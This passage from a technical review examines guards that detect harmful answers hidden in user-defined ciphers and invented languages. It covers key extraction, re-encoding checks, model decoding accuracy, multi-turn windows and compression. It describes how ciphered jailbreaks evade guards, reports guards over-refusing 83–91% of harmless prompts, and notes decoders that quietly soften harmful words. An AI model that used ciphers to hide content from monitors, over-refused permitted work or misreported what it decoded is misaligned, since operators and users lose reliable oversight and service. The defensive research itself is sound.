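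Judging both texts reduced successful attacks for every guard on both models, but also increased over-refusal every time. Three of the five guards then refused 83% to 91% of harmless prompts. Changing the thresholds or using a decoder ten times larger did not remove the trade-off. None of the 30 combinations measured kept successful attacks at or below 40% while refusing fewer than 70% of harmless prompts.

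These refusal rates are far higher than a chat service would see in normal use, because the harmless prompts came from a benchmark designed to provoke unnecessary refusals. Much of the increase came from images, because transcribing them gave the guard new text to flag. Ciphered answers are more like the study's text prompts, and decoding reduced WildGuard's refusals of harmless text prompts from 79% to 68%.

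The conclusion that decoding alone is worth little also depends heavily on the attack that used program code. After correction for the number of comparisons, decoding produced a statistically significant gain in none of the ten pairings of guard and model when the analysis included that attack, and in nine when it did not. Excluding the attack also reduced the number of pairings with a significant gain from judging both texts, from eight to two.

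Decoding a letter cipher exactly loses nothing, since it recovers the same words in the same order. Decoding code words is similar, as long as the decoder changes nothing else. Most of the damage in this study came from asking for a one- or two-sentence summary, which a guard for ciphered answers doesn't need. The guard does need a way to check that its decoder hasn't summarised the answer anyway.

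The method made 2.2 times as many calls to the guarded model as the guard alone and took 1.9 times as long. Like DecipherGuard, it decodes prompts. All five guards judged only what the user sent, so a harmful answer to a request that passed would reach the user unchecked.

### Decoding an answer with the user's key

Sharma and colleagues built a decoder for answers that can use a key the user made up. They used it to grade jailbreak attempts, not as a guard, because they could not mark an answer against a checklist until it was in plain English.

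The grader decodes an answer with two calls to a language model. In the first, the model reads the prompt and decides whether the prompt is likely to produce an answer in something other than plain English. It also writes instructions for decoding such an answer, including any table of letters or words that the user defined. In the second call, the model gets the instructions and the answer, but not the prompt, and writes out the plaintext. Another model then grades the plaintext.

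In the second call, the model must decode the whole message without summarising it or correcting its mistakes, and must keep technical terms as they are. It must also leave any text already in plain English unchanged. In the prompt's example, the guarded model was supposed to write every word backwards but refused in ordinary English, so a decoder that blindly reversed the words would have turned a readable refusal into nonsense.

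Keeping the prompt away from the second call also means the decoder has only the key to go on. A decoder that has read "when does the train leave?" may write "train" in its plaintext simply because the question mentions one. Because the first call has not seen the answer, it cannot adjust the key to make the answer come out sensibly, but it also misses any key that first appears in the answer, as when a user asks the model to make up its own code and explain it.

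Apart from two differences, the same two calls would work in a grader and a live guard. A grader can wait until the answer is finished and take as long as it needs, but a live guard has to decide while the user waits. The guard also has no checklist of expected harmful content to compare the answer against.

### A guard for the kite

The parts described so far are enough to build a decode-then-judge guard for in-context ciphers. The untested example below has four steps: extract the key from the conversation, use it to decode the answer, re-encode the result to check it, and judge both the ciphered and decoded answers.

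To extract the key in the kite example, a language model reads the conversation x and returns a table with two rows, train → kite and noon → blue, and a note that the code replaces whole words. A program can then check that all four words occur in the conversation, which guards against a key that the model has partly invented. The conversation may also contain instructions that the user addressed to the extractor, but a table leaves little room for them to reach the next step. Sharma and colleagues took a similar precaution by telling their decoder not to alter the message even if the decoding instructions included a request to do so.

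A guard can apply the key by program or by model. A program reverses the table and replaces "kite" with "train" and "blue" with "noon", which gives

m̂ = D(y, k̂) = "the train leaves at noon"

where k̂ is the extracted key and m̂ the decoded text. The program has to make all its replacements in one pass. If the user had swapped two words, so that "train" meant "kite" and "kite" meant "train", a program that replaced them one after the other would change "kite" to "train" and then straight back again.

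For letter tables, a program is better because it makes no mistakes however long the answer is, while language models can make mistakes when they decode letter by letter. The choice is less clear for code words. A program that looks for "kite" will miss "kites" unless it has a rule for plurals. It would also turn "the kite leaves at blue from the blue platform" into "the train leaves at noon from the noon platform", even though the second "blue" is a color. A language model would probably get both cases right. It would also be the only option for an invented language with its own grammar, which no simple table can describe.

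Sometimes the user gives the key as a program. Running a stranger's code is dangerous, and *CASHEWS* has the same problem when it must run part of a suspicious package to decode the rest. It runs only that part, in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the code can do no damage. A guard could do the same, with a time limit.

Next, the guard encodes its decoded text with the extracted key and compares the result with the model's answer:

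ŷ = E(m̂, k̂), which should equal y

E is the encoding function, the reverse of D. A program can do this step even if a language model did the decoding, because replacing words from a table is mechanical. The table below shows the result the check would give in five cases, all starting from the answer "the kite leaves at blue".

| What happened | Decoded text | Encoded again | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
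| Nothing went wrong | the train leaves at noon | the kite leaves at blue | Yes |
| The decoder reworded the answer | the train departs at midday | the kite departs at midday | No |
| The decoder left out the time | the train leaves | the kite leaves | No |
| The extractor took "kite" to mean "ferry" | the ferry leaves at noon | the kite leaves at blue | Yes |
| The extractor found no key | the kite leaves at blue | the kite leaves at blue | Yes |

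The second and third rows show the kind of loss that weakened the guards in *Blind, Not Weak*, and the check catches both. It would also catch a model that refused to write out a harmful plaintext, because encoding the refusal would not reproduce the ciphered answer.

The last two rows show the weakness of this check. Any key that pairs words one to one will match, even a wrong one, because encoding undoes the decoding. The check therefore tests whether the decoder applied the key faithfully, not whether the key is correct. To test the key, the guard has to go back to the conversation. "Ferry" doesn't occur there, so the program that looks up each word would reject the fourth row. The decoded text should also make sense as a reply, and a train time answers the user's question while a ferry time doesn't. If the extractor finds no key, the judge has only the conversation and the undecoded answer,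 which is what an exchange classifier has anyway.

The guard can't require a perfect match between the original answer and the re-encoded one, because the guarded model makes mistakes too. If the model forgot to encode one word and wrote "the train leaves at blue", the guard would decode this as "the train leaves at noon" and re-encode it as "the kite leaves at blue", which differs from the original even though the decoding was correct. Invented languages make this problem worse, because they may have several correct ways to say the same thing, so a faithful decoding might be worded differently when re-encoded.

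When Zhang, Feng and colleagues measured whether guard models could decode ciphers, requiring an exact match marked genuine decodings as failures. They therefore also accepted a decoding if it contained the plaintext, or if it had a character similarity to the plaintext of at least 0.75 and included at least 0.6 of its content words. They needed the content-word requirement because two texts with the same standard opening can be 90% similar in characters even when the harmful part is missing from one of them.

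Those limits suit a test of whether a model can decode at all, but they are too loose for this guard. Suppose the decoder wrongly gave "the train leaves at nine". Encoded again, this would be "the kite leaves at nine", which matches the real answer in 20 of 23 characters (87%) and in two of its three content words, "kite" and "leaves". It would pass both limits even though the departure time, the only thing the user asked for, is wrong. It would be safer to require an exact match on numbers, quantities and every word in the key, and to allow some variation elsewhere.

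When the texts don't match, the guard can try again with a stronger model, but it still needs a rule for answers it cannot decode. *ClawGuard* (2026), which checks the commands an agent wants to run on a computer, asks the user to approve heavily disguised ones. That makes sense there because the guard protects the user. In a chat where the user set up the code, asking the user to approve the answer would achieve nothing.

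### Judging both texts

In the example, the judge now has "the train leaves at noon" and "the kite leaves at blue", with the conversation for context. Neither is harmful, so the user gets the answer.

Because the operator keeps train times private but shares ferry times, the judge flags the decoded text and the guard blocks the answer. If the user had defined "ferry" as "kite" instead, the same answer would decode to a ferry time and the guard would let it through. The guard handles both cases correctly if it extracts the right key each time.

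The undecoded text is worth judging too, because an answer may be only partly in code, with the harmful part in plain words, or the decoder may have made a mistake that the check missed. But as in *Blind, Not Weak*, judging a second text gives the guard another chance to block a harmless answer. If the guard wrongly blocks a share p of harmless answers on the undecoded text and a share q on the decoded text, the share it wrongly blocks overall is at least the larger of the two and at most p + q.

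How much this matters depends on how many conversations go through the decoder. A guard could use a yes-or-no question, like the one in Sharma and colleagues' grader, to pick out conversations that seem to contain a code, and decode only those. Suppose 1 in 1,000 conversations is decoded, and the judge wrongly blocks 10% of harmless decoded answers. The extra refusals would come to at most 1 in 10,000 conversations, but they would still affect one in ten of the harmless users who write in code. To find out whether the guard works for those users, an operator would have to measure its results for them separately.

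Asking first whether a code is in use also saves time, because the guard can skip decoding when it finds none. Extracting a key requires reading the whole conversation, though the guard can do this while the guarded model is still starting its answer. Applying a table by program takes almost no time. Decoding with a language model is slower, because the model has to write out the entire answer again. If the guard misses a code at the first yes-or-no question, the coded answer never reaches the decoder.

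The guard also has to keep up with an answer as the user receives it. This is easy with code words and letter tables, because the guard can decode each word as soon as it is complete. In the kite example, the answer has revealed nothing private by "the kite leaves at", so the guard only needs to hold back the next word until it has decoded it. But if the model writes the whole answer backwards, the last word comes first, and the guard may have to hold everything back until the answer is finished.

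## How accurately do models decode a cipher or language taught in the conversation?

In the kite example, a program applied the key, but a code too irregular for a table needs a language model to decode it. In published tests, models' decoding accuracy ranges from nearly perfect to very poor, partly because the ciphers differ and partly because researchers score the results differently.

### Scoring a decoding

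Exact match is the share of texts that a model decodes without a single error. One wrong letter in a long text costs as much as a page of nonsense. Two gentler measures start from the edit distance L, the smallest number of characters that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the decoded text into the plaintext:

character error rate = L / (length of the plaintext)

edit similarity = 1 − L / (length of the longer text)

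The fraction in the second formula is the normalised edit distance. Papers often report the similarity instead, where 1 is a perfect score, but some still call that similarity a distance.

Suppose an answer should decode to "the train leaves at noon". One decoder writes "tha train leavas at noom" and another writes "the train leaves at nine". Each is three edits away from the 24-character plaintext, so both have a character error rate of 12.5% and a similarity of 0.875, and neither is an exact match. A guard could still judge the misspelt text correctly, but it could not tell from the well-spelt text that the time was wrong.

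Exact match also depends heavily on length. If a model gets each character right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it decodes a text of n characters perfectly with probability p^n. At 99% accuracy per character and 300 characters,

0.99^300 ≈ 0.049

so the text comes out perfect about 5% of the time. But it contains only three errors on average, among about fifty words, and most readers would follow it easily. The table gives the same calculation for other cases. Its last column is roughly the length of an average Claude.ai answer, at four characters to a token.

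| Accuracy per character | Perfect at 24 characters | Perfect at 300 characters | Perfect at 2,400 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 79% | 5% | Almost never |
| 99.9% | 98% | 74% | 9% |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 97% | 79% |

A decoder that gets 99.9% of characters right looks excellent on a one-line test and poor on a full answer. Its error rate is the same in both, but a full answer has more characters to get wrong.

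Real errors are not independent. A model that misreads one row of a letter table will repeat the mistake wherever that letter occurs, and a model that loses its place may get everything after that point wrong. Clustered errors affect fewer texts, so exact match is higher than the formula predicts for the same error rate.

Language models also sometimes write a plausible wrong word, a mistake that a letter-by-letter program would never make. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (Maskey, Zhu and Naseem, 2025) gives several examples from a Caesar cipher. Gemini 1.5 Pro decoded "the discovery of CRISPR-Cas9", a gene-editing tool, as "the construction of blue box9". It got the rest of the sentence right, and the edit similarity was 0.70. In another sentence it turned "the parties agree" into "the answers judge", for a similarity of 0.86. Both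 scores are fairly high, but the first decoding lost the one term that a guard concerned with biology would need.

Similarity scores also stay well above zero for completely wrong answers, because two unrelated English texts share letters by chance. Maskey and colleagues put this baseline at about 0.19.

### Nine ciphers with one example of each

Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, gave five models texts in nine ciphers and asked for the plaintext. The prompt named all nine ciphers and gave one worked example of each, but did not say which one applied. The researchers averaged three scores: exact match, edit similarity, and BLEU, which measures how many short runs of words two texts share. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 0.99 for the Caesar cipher and 0.98 for Morse code, but 0.07 for Bacon's cipher, which writes each letter as a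 group of five As and Bs. Nonsense averages 0.06, with zero on two of the measures and 0.19 on the third, so 0.07 is a total failure.

The benchmark by Maskey and colleagues used the same nine ciphers on 501 ordinary texts and reported exact match separately. It also included o4-mini, a model that reasons before it answers. The table shows the results with the worked examples in the prompt. Its token column compares the lengths of the ciphertext and plaintext in GPT-4 tokens.

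| Cipher | Tokens, relative to plaintext | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesar (each letter moves three places) | 2.5 | 99% | 90% | 90% |
| Atbash (the alphabet reversed) | 2.4 | 90% | 17% | 88% |
| Morse code | 6.9 | 95% | 86% | 88% |
| Bacon (five As and Bs per letter) | 7.9 | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Rail fence (letters written in a zigzag) | 2.3 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Vigenère (a keyword sets a new shift for each letter) | 2.4 | 3% | 3% | 3% |
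| Playfair (a keyword grid replaces pairs of letters) | 2.3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| RSA (a number for each character) | 13.7 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| AES (a modern standard, with a random key) | 4.8 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The prompt did not contain the keywords for Vigenère and Playfair or the key for AES, so a model's failure to decode these ciphers shows little about how well it decodes when it has the key. Caesar, Atbash, Morse and Bacon are better tests because each has a fixed table that a model could know from training or recover from the example.

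Maskey and colleagues explain the differences among these by how often a cipher appears in training data and how many tokens it produces. A tokenizer stores common English words whole, so "leaves" may be a single token, but it breaks the same word in cipher into fragments. Even a simple letter cipher therefore more than doubles the number of tokens. The model also has to work out which letters each fragment contains before it can replace them.

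Token inflation by itself doesn't explain much of the difference in accuracy. Morse and Bacon inflate a text by similar amounts, but Claude decoded nearly all of the Morse and almost none of the Bacon. Rail fence inflates a text less than Caesar does, and every model failed at it. Familiarity fits the results better. Caesar and Atbash are equally simple and use the same number of tokens, but GPT-4o decoded 90% of Caesar and 17% of Atbash. Web pages about ciphers nearly always show the Caesar shift of three.

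The researchers conclude that models can decode only what they saw in training and cannot generalise to arbitrary substitutions. That is a fair reading for GPT-4o. It is harder to tell for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o4-mini, which score about 90% on Atbash, because Atbash is an old, well-documented cipher that they may have seen in training. A better test would use a substitution table invented for the purpose, and one row of the benchmark happens to come close to this.

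RSA is strong encryption when its numbers are very large, but Maskey and colleagues used a modulus of only 3233 and encrypted each character separately with the same key. Each character therefore always becomes the same number, such as 1992 for a space and 1313 for an "e", and the worked example in the prompt reveals most of the common letters. With that example, the start of another of their samples, 2159 2170 1313 1992 281 2185 2160 2412, can be read as "The cour", presumably the beginning of "The court". The example has no "f", "k" or "p", so few texts could be decoded perfectly, but a model that used it would have got most of each text right. None of the seven models did, and their edit similarities ranged from 0.13 to 0.24, about what nonsense would score. The name RSA may have led them to treat the text as undecipherable, or they may have lost track of the long strings of numbers.

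The type and length of the text mattered too. Exact match was lower on Shakespeare than on ordinary prose, by 9 points for Claude and 16 for GPT-4o. With examples in the prompt, GPT-4o perfectly decoded 33% of famous quotations and 21% of social media posts. Claude lost only 1 point when texts went from up to 100 characters to about 300, but GPT-4o lost 10 and GPT-4o mini 19. A model that decodes partly by predicting likely English will do worst on unusual English, such as an answer full of quantities and technical names.

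### When the prompt states the key

Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, ran a test closer to a guard's situation. They also used Caesar ciphers, but told the model the shift, so the whole key was in the prompt. They compared the common shift of three with shifts that are rarer on the web, and they compared English sentences with strings of made-up words. If a model applies the rule, neither change should affect its accuracy.

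Both changes had a large effect. The models compared included GPT-4o and two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, and of these five only GPT-4o had much success. When the prompt let it answer freely, GPT-4o wrote out the letter mappings before decoding but not before encoding. Each figure below comes from 25 texts.

| Shift | Decoding English | Decoding made-up words | Encoding English | Encoding made-up words |
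|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 28% | 64% | 4% |
| 6 | 80% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| 9 | 68% | 32% | 0% | 4% |

Musawi and Lu attribute the gap between shifts to contamination, meaning that the model's training data included the test material or something very similar. The drop on made-up words suggests that GPT-4o used its knowledge of English to complete words it had partly decoded. The made-up words represent names, serial numbers and other strings that a guard could not predict from knowledge of English.

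Decoding was much easier than encoding, which favours the guard because it only has to read the cipher, while the guarded model has to write it. However, GPT-4o wrote out its reasoning only when decoding, so the comparison may exaggerate the difference. Also, if the guarded model makes mistakes when encoding, even a perfect decoder would reproduce them in the plaintext.

GPT-4o was more accurate when it wrote out the steps. When the prompt asked for only the answer, its exact match on English fell from 82% to 64% at a shift of three, from 40% to 11% at six, and from 34% to 4% at nine. These figures average encoding and decoding. The character error rate at a shift of nine rose from 24% to 56%, so most of the text was wrong.

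In one version of the test, the model had to write a lookup table of all the letters before its answer. Nearly all of GPT-4o's tables were in the correct format, and all of those were right. But its exact match on English was 80% at a shift of three, 10% at six and 2% at nine. Almost all of these errors came from misapplying a correct table, so a guard that uses a model to extract the key and a program to apply it would have avoided them.

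Llama 3.1 8B and 70B both scored zero on exact match throughout, but the smaller model got more characters wrong. On English with a shift of three and a free choice of format, the character error rate was 87% for the 8B model and 72% for the 70B model. Neither is accurate enough to use, though the larger model made some progress.

Models that must answer at once make mistakes even on a public encoding. *Base64Bench* tested models on encoding and decoding base64 without reasoning or tools. Base64 joins the 8-bit codes of neighbouring characters and cuts the result into 6-bit pieces, so one character of ciphertext can depend on two characters of plaintext. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was perfect 75.9% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4 was perfect 73.7% of the time. A short program decodes base64 without error, so a guard has good reason to call one.

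### Languages taught from notes

Research on teaching languages in the prompt began with real languages that models had hardly seen. *Rashid* recounts that Tanzer and colleagues (2023) had models translate Kalamang, a language with very few speakers, using word meanings, translated sentences and a grammar book in the prompt. Aycock and colleagues (2024) later found that the gains from grammar books came largely from their example sentences and vocabulary, and much less from their grammar explanations.

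Real rare languages are hard to test with because few people can check the translations. *Rashid* instead enciphers the letters of ten well-known languages, including French, Hindi and Turkish, and presents each to the model as newly discovered. French, for example, becomes "Gerestal". The grammar stays the same but no word looks familiar, and the researchers can undo the cipher and score the output with existing French tools.

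GPT-5.1 then received progressively more help: a word list covering the input, three similar passages with translations, the dictionary forms of words, grammatical labels, and notes on word order. Its translations into English improved as these materials accumulated. Even with all of them, only 11.9% of the English translations scored above the minimum on a measure that deducts points for errors and gives the minimum score for a single critical error. On a measure of character overlap, where 100 is perfect, a sample covering five of the languages averaged 26 with no materials, 42 with all of them, and 61 when the model translated the original languages without a cipher.

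The notes hardly helped with translation from English into the new language, where about 1% of the translations did better than the worst score. As with GPT-4o and the Caesar cipher, reading was easier than writing. A user who taught a chatbot a language with a full foreign grammar would probably get very poor answers in it. The invented languages that matter to a guard are the ones simple enough for the guarded model to write, and these should also be easier to read than a disguised form of Telugu.

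The errors in *Rashid* show what could go wrong for a guard that relies on a user's word list:

| What went wrong | Correct translation | What the model wrote |
|---|---|---|
| The list lacked that form of the word | about one hour ago | the usual hour is |
| The lookup returned a word with similar spelling | parasocial relationships | paranoid relationships |
| The model ignored a word that the list did contain | According to the solar panels | solar panels |

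All three outputs are ordinary English, and a judge that saw only the translation would not suspect them. Replacing the word list with one that covered nearly every word in every form improved translation into English, by more than 10 points for German on a measure of meaning. Translation remained well below the model's performance without a cipher, because a complete word list doesn't show which sense of a word applies or how idioms work.

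*Rashid* also tested whether GPT-5.1 could break the letter cipher, in which case it would have been reading French rather than learning Gerestal. For 150 texts in five of the languages, the paper prompted the model to guess the language, work out the cipher, restore the original text and then translate it. For French, Hindi, Turkish and Telugu, the model consistently guessed that the hidden language was English. Its "restored" texts had almost nothing in common with the originals. Its English translations scored 36 with the word lists and examples and 23 without them, slightly worse in both cases than when it translated directly. So the model did not break the cipher, and whatever it understood came from the materials in the prompt.

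Newer models still get a modest benefit from such materials. *Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning* (2026) asked models to work out structural features of 127 languages from translated sentence pairs, with the foreign side in cipher. Gemma 4 could name the language 64% of the time without the cipher and never with it. With the cipher in place, raising the number of sentence pairs from 16 to 128 improved accuracy by 2.8 points for Gemma 4 and 2.3 for Qwen3.6. Mismatching the 128 pairs, so that the English no longer translated the sentence beside it, lowered accuracy by 5.3 and 6.1 points, respectively. The models were clearly using the pairs, but having eight times as many made little difference. The test measured what they inferred about grammar, which is a different task from decoding a message.

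### Translating a code and thinking in it

An exchange classifier that writes nothing out has to do any decoding internally. Tests in which models write out the decoded text provide little evidence of whether a model can decode internally.

The experiment by Fang and colleagues is closer to a guard's task, because their models had to judge partly coded text. Gemma 2 judged the sentiment of product reviews correctly 80.8% of the time under the random code, which nobody could decode, and 85.0% under the fixed one, where guessing would give 50%. Most of its correct judgments therefore needed no decoding, because the words left in plain English carried enough of the meaning. A guard may likewise judge a coded answer correctly without understanding the code, and then fail on an answer where only the coded words matter.

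More examples helped Llama 3.1 8B on the product reviews, where the gap between the fixed and the random code grew from 4.7 points with 5 examples to 10.1 points with 50. On two other tasks, choosing how a passage continues and working out what a pronoun refers to, the gap stayed between 0.5 and 3.4 points regardless of the number of examples. The 70-billion-parameter version was more accurate under both codes, but the gap was no wider. The researchers also tended to pick examples that contained the coded words of the test question, which favored the model. Both codes made the task nearly impossible when they covered more than about 70% of the vocabulary.

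*Rashid* compared the two approaches most directly. It gave GPT-5.1 questions about general knowledge, logical entailment and story endings, written in the enciphered languages. In one condition, the model answered directly from the coded text with the notes provided. In another, it first used the notes to translate the question into English, then answered the English version. Translating first worked best on all three kinds of question, but the model was still far less accurate than it was without the cipher.

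Other work supports this. According to *Rashid*, Guo, Sleight and Roger found in *All Code, No Thought* (2025) that models could not consistently reason in ciphered text, even when given the rules of a simple shift cipher. They tested models writing their own reasoning in code, which is harder than judging someone else's text. Still, if the guard's model doesn't know a code from training, writing out the plaintext first seems better than judging the ciphered text directly, provided that the plaintext is accurate and not a loose summary like those in *Blind, Not Weak*.

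### Decoders that decline

All of these figures come from harmless text, but a guard needs its decoder most when the text is harmful. In their safety study, Maskey and colleagues also enciphered 100 harmful instructions and 100 harmful answers, using only the Caesar, Atbash, Morse and Bacon ciphers, and asked the models only to decode them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's exact match fell from 71% on harmless text to 51% on harmful answers and 46% on harmful instructions. These averages include Bacon's cipher, which the model could not read whether the text was harmful or not. Without Bacon, exact match fell from 95% to 68% on harmful answers and 61% on harmful instructions.

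Safety training is the likely cause, and the scores allow a rough check. Suppose that Claude refused a share r of the texts, that a refusal has the edit similarity of nonsense, 0.19, and that every other decoding was perfect. Then

average similarity = (1 − r) + 0.19 r

For harmful answers in the Caesar cipher, the average similarity was 0.83, which gives r ≈ 21% and a predicted exact match of 79%, compared with a measured 78%. The prediction for Morse code also fits fairly well, at 74% against a measured 71%. So in these two ciphers, the model seems to have either decoded the text or declined.

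With Atbash, by contrast, if refusals alone had lowered the similarity to 0.96, about 5% of answers would have been refusals and 95% exact matches, but only 56% matched exactly. Claude must have decoded most of the other answers with only small errors. The researchers report that models often replaced the harmful word with a similar harmless one, which leaves nearly all of the text intact. This is worse for a guard than a refusal, because a plaintext with one softened word looks like a successful decoding. A refusal is easy to notice and is itself a sign of harm, since Claude decoded 99% of the harmless Caesar texts perfectly.

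How much accuracy drops on harmful text depends on the model. GPT-4o scored 48% on harmless text and 47% on harmful answers, and on the Caesar cipher it scored higher on the harmful answers (95%) than on the harmless text (90%). GPT-4o mini fell from 36% to 18%. Some of these differences may come from the kinds of text used rather than their harmfulness, because the harmful answers were only short opening lines, while the harmless texts ranged from legal prose to Shakespeare. The harmless scores also match those of the larger benchmark to two decimal places, so they probably come from its 501 texts per cipher rather than the 78 that the safety study lists.

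If the decoder is a safety-trained model, its accuracy on harmless text overstates its accuracy on harmful text. An operator could avoid this problem by using a decoder without refusal training or by having a program apply the key.

### Newer models

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o date from 2024, and their makers have replaced them several times since. GPT-5.1, the newest model in *Rashid*, dates from 2025. There may be no published exact-match result for a 2026 frontier model on a private cipher whose key is in the prompt, and none that compares the same model with and without visible reasoning. The closest comparison is between GPT-4o and o4-mini, a reasoning model. On Atbash, GPT-4o scored 17% exact match and o4-mini scored 88%, but the two did equally well on Caesar, which GPT-4o could already decode.

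*Encrypted Skills Can Become New Security Exploits* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents, suggests some progress. The best open model, Muse Glimmer 30B, recovered the full instruction from a Caesar cipher 84.2% of the time. When the attack had an extra decryption stage, GPT-6 Sol had the highest rate of any model tested, 94.2%. These rates depend partly on whether the agent tried to decode the text at all. The Caesar cipher is also one of the most familiar ciphers, so success with it is weak evidence that a model can decode text using a table that a user has just made up.

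Models in 2026 have become good at breaking ciphers, which is a different skill from reading them. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026) asked agents to find working attacks on cryptographic schemes. Claude Mythos 5 broke 85.7% of the schemes in the benchmark's first tier as originally specified, and the weakest of the five models, GLM-5.2, broke 65.3%. An agent that can do this can surely write a short program to reverse a letter table, so the copying errors of 2024 matter less wherever the guard can run code. This doesn't help a classifier that must score each token as it arrives, because it cannot stop to write a program.

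The same benchmark had to leave out GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 because their safeguards blocked the evaluation. Those safeguards might allow a guard's requests, because decoding a message with its key is less alarming than cryptanalysis. But a company that builds a decoder on a recent model would have to check that the model's safeguards don't block the decoding.

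## What happens when the key is spread over several turns?

In the kite example so far, the user gave the whole key in one message. A user can also give it in pieces, and a guard can decode an answer only if it receives every piece used in that answer. Suppose the user says in the first message that "kite" means the train and in the second that "blue" means noon. In the third, the user says that "garden" means the station and asks when the kite leaves. The model answers "the kite leaves the garden at blue".

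| What the guard receives besides the answer | Definitions it has | Best decoding it can produce |
|---|---|---|
| The third message | garden | the kite leaves the station at blue |
| The second and third messages | blue, garden | the kite leaves the station at noon |
| All three messages | kite, blue, garden | the train leaves the station at noon |

The second row is the most misleading because "The kite leaves the station at noon" is a grammatical sentence, and nothing marks "kite" as a word that still needs decoding. Re-encoding the sentence would not reveal this either. If the operator keeps train times private but shares ferry times, the guard has decoded the departure time but not the word that determines whether the answer is allowed.

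An input classifier that reads one message at a time is also at a disadvantage, because a passing remark that someone calls the train a kite looks less like an agreement to speak in code than three such definitions in a row.

### How far back a guard can look

Many guards have a fixed limit on how much text they can read at once, usually 1,024 or 2,048 tokens according to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026). HaloGuard, an open multilingual guard, splits longer inputs into overlapping windows, judges each one separately, and flags the whole input if any window is unsafe. For example, 1,024-token windows might start every 512 tokens.

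Splitting a conversation into windows works well when the harmful passage is all in one place. With a cipher, the guard needs the definitions and the answer in the same window. If the span from the start of the earliest definition to the end of the answer is 512 tokens or fewer, some window always contains all of it. If the span is more than 1,024 tokens, no window does, and in between it depends on where the windows fall. In a conversation with 300 tokens per turn, no window contains both the start of the first turn and the end of the fourth. Combining the windows' verdicts doesn't help, because each verdict is based on only part of what the guard needs to decode the answer. Separate input and output-only classifiers have the same problem. These conclusions follow from the window sizes, not from an experiment with ciphers.

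Giving the guard the whole conversation solves the decoding problem but can make other kinds of detection worse. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) varied how many user messages a jailbreak detector scored at once, from a single message to the full history. The detector pairs those messages with the start of a compliant reply and calculates how training on that pair would change the model's parameters. It then compares this change with the one that harmful requests typically produce.

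The test set contained 537 human-written jailbreaks spread over several turns and 2,000 WildChat conversations standing in for harmless traffic. The measure was the chance that a random jailbreak would score higher than a random harmless conversation, so 0.5 is guessing. On Llama 3.1 8B, the detector scored 0.81 with one message at a time, 0.76 with three and 0.74 with the full history. The gap was wider in conversations with seven or more user messages, where the detector scored 0.86 with single messages and 0.74 with the full history. The researchers attribute the drop to dilution, in which each unrelated message pulls the overall signal away from the harmful direction.

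The order reversed on Qwen2.5 7B, where the full history did best. But it scored only 0.59, against 0.56 for single messages, so neither worked well. The detector also never reads the model's answers, and it measures how harmful a text seems overall, which is different from looking up a definition. The result is still a reason to separate finding definitions from judging harm. A guard could search the whole conversation for definitions, then judge only the decoded answer and the few turns around it.

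### What rereading costs

A guard that rereads the history at every turn processes the early turns many times. If a conversation has ten turns of 300 tokens, the guard reads 300 tokens at the first check, 600 at the second, and so on:

300 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 300 × 55 = 16,500 tokens

A guard that reads each turn once needs only 3,000. For n turns of equal length, rereading the whole conversation at every turn takes (n + 1) / 2 times as much reading, which is 5.5 times at ten turns and 15.5 times at thirty.

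The caching that the exchange classifier uses within one answer can also work between turns. Suppose that reusing a stored token takes a tenth as much compute as reading a new one. The ten-turn conversation then takes as much compute as reading 3,000 + 0.1 × 13,500 = 4,350 new tokens. The table compares this with other ways of reading the conversation.

| What the guard reads at each turn | Cost over 10 turns | Cost over 30 turns |
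|---|---|---|
| The new turn only | 3,000 | 9,000 |
| The last three turns | 8,100 | 26,100 |
| The whole history, without caching | 16,500 | 139,500 |
| The whole history, with caching | 4,350 | 22,050 |

The three-turn window costs more than the cached history because it drops its oldest turn at every step. The text then starts differently each time, and a model that reads from left to right cannot reuse results it computed after a different beginning. At ten turns, the full history is cheaper as long as reusing a token costs less than about 38% of reading a new one. The table leaves out the operator's cost of storing the results while the user is away.

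### What survives compression

Another way to save tokens is to shorten the conversation before the guard reads it. Kim (2026), in *Defensive M2S*, copied the user's messages word for word into a single list and dropped the model's replies. He fine-tuned three guards on 779 conversations in this form and tested them on 2,037 jailbreak conversations. Qwen3Guard with a bulleted list did best, catching 93.8% of the jailbreaks while reading 173 tokens per conversation instead of 3,231.

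The other guards did worse on the lists than on whole conversations. Kim tried three formats: bullets, numbers, and a layout resembling Python code.

| Guard | Caught when trained on whole conversations | Caught with the best list format | Caught with the worst list format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 54.9% | 93.8% | 30.6% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard | 99.0% | 87.8% | 67.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 75.1% | 24.5% | 17.2% |

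Qwen3Guard caught only 33.6% when the same messages were listed with numbers instead of bullets. This large drop suggests that the guard learned something about the layout as well as the content during training. Kim measured false alarms only for Llama Guard, which wrongly flagged 1% to 2% of 93 harmless conversations. We therefore can't tell how much of Qwen3Guard's 93.8% came from flagging more conversations of every kind.

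Kim did not test ciphers, but a code table that the user typed should survive this compression, because the list keeps the user's exact words. If the user asks the model to make up a code and explain it, the compression would remove the model's table. It also removes the coded answers, so a guard for ciphered answers would have to add the latest one back.

*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) describes a framework that compresses the conversation much further, to eight numbers per turn. Three measure how far the topic has moved since the start, how much sensitive information the model has disclosed, and whether its refusals are becoming rarer. The others are the length of the reply, the turn number, the number of newly named entities, and scores from a refusal classifier and an ordinary moderation filter. A small neural network with a running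 memory processes these numbers after each turn and outputs a risk score.

On 240 synthetic test conversations, this network separated risky from harmless ones almost perfectly, scoring 0.993 on the measure Sheta and colleagues used. After training on synthetic data alone, it scored about 0.92 on 972 conversations that included attacks written by people. Qwen3Guard, reading the full transcripts, scored 0.997, but a small version of Llama Guard 3 scored 0.695.

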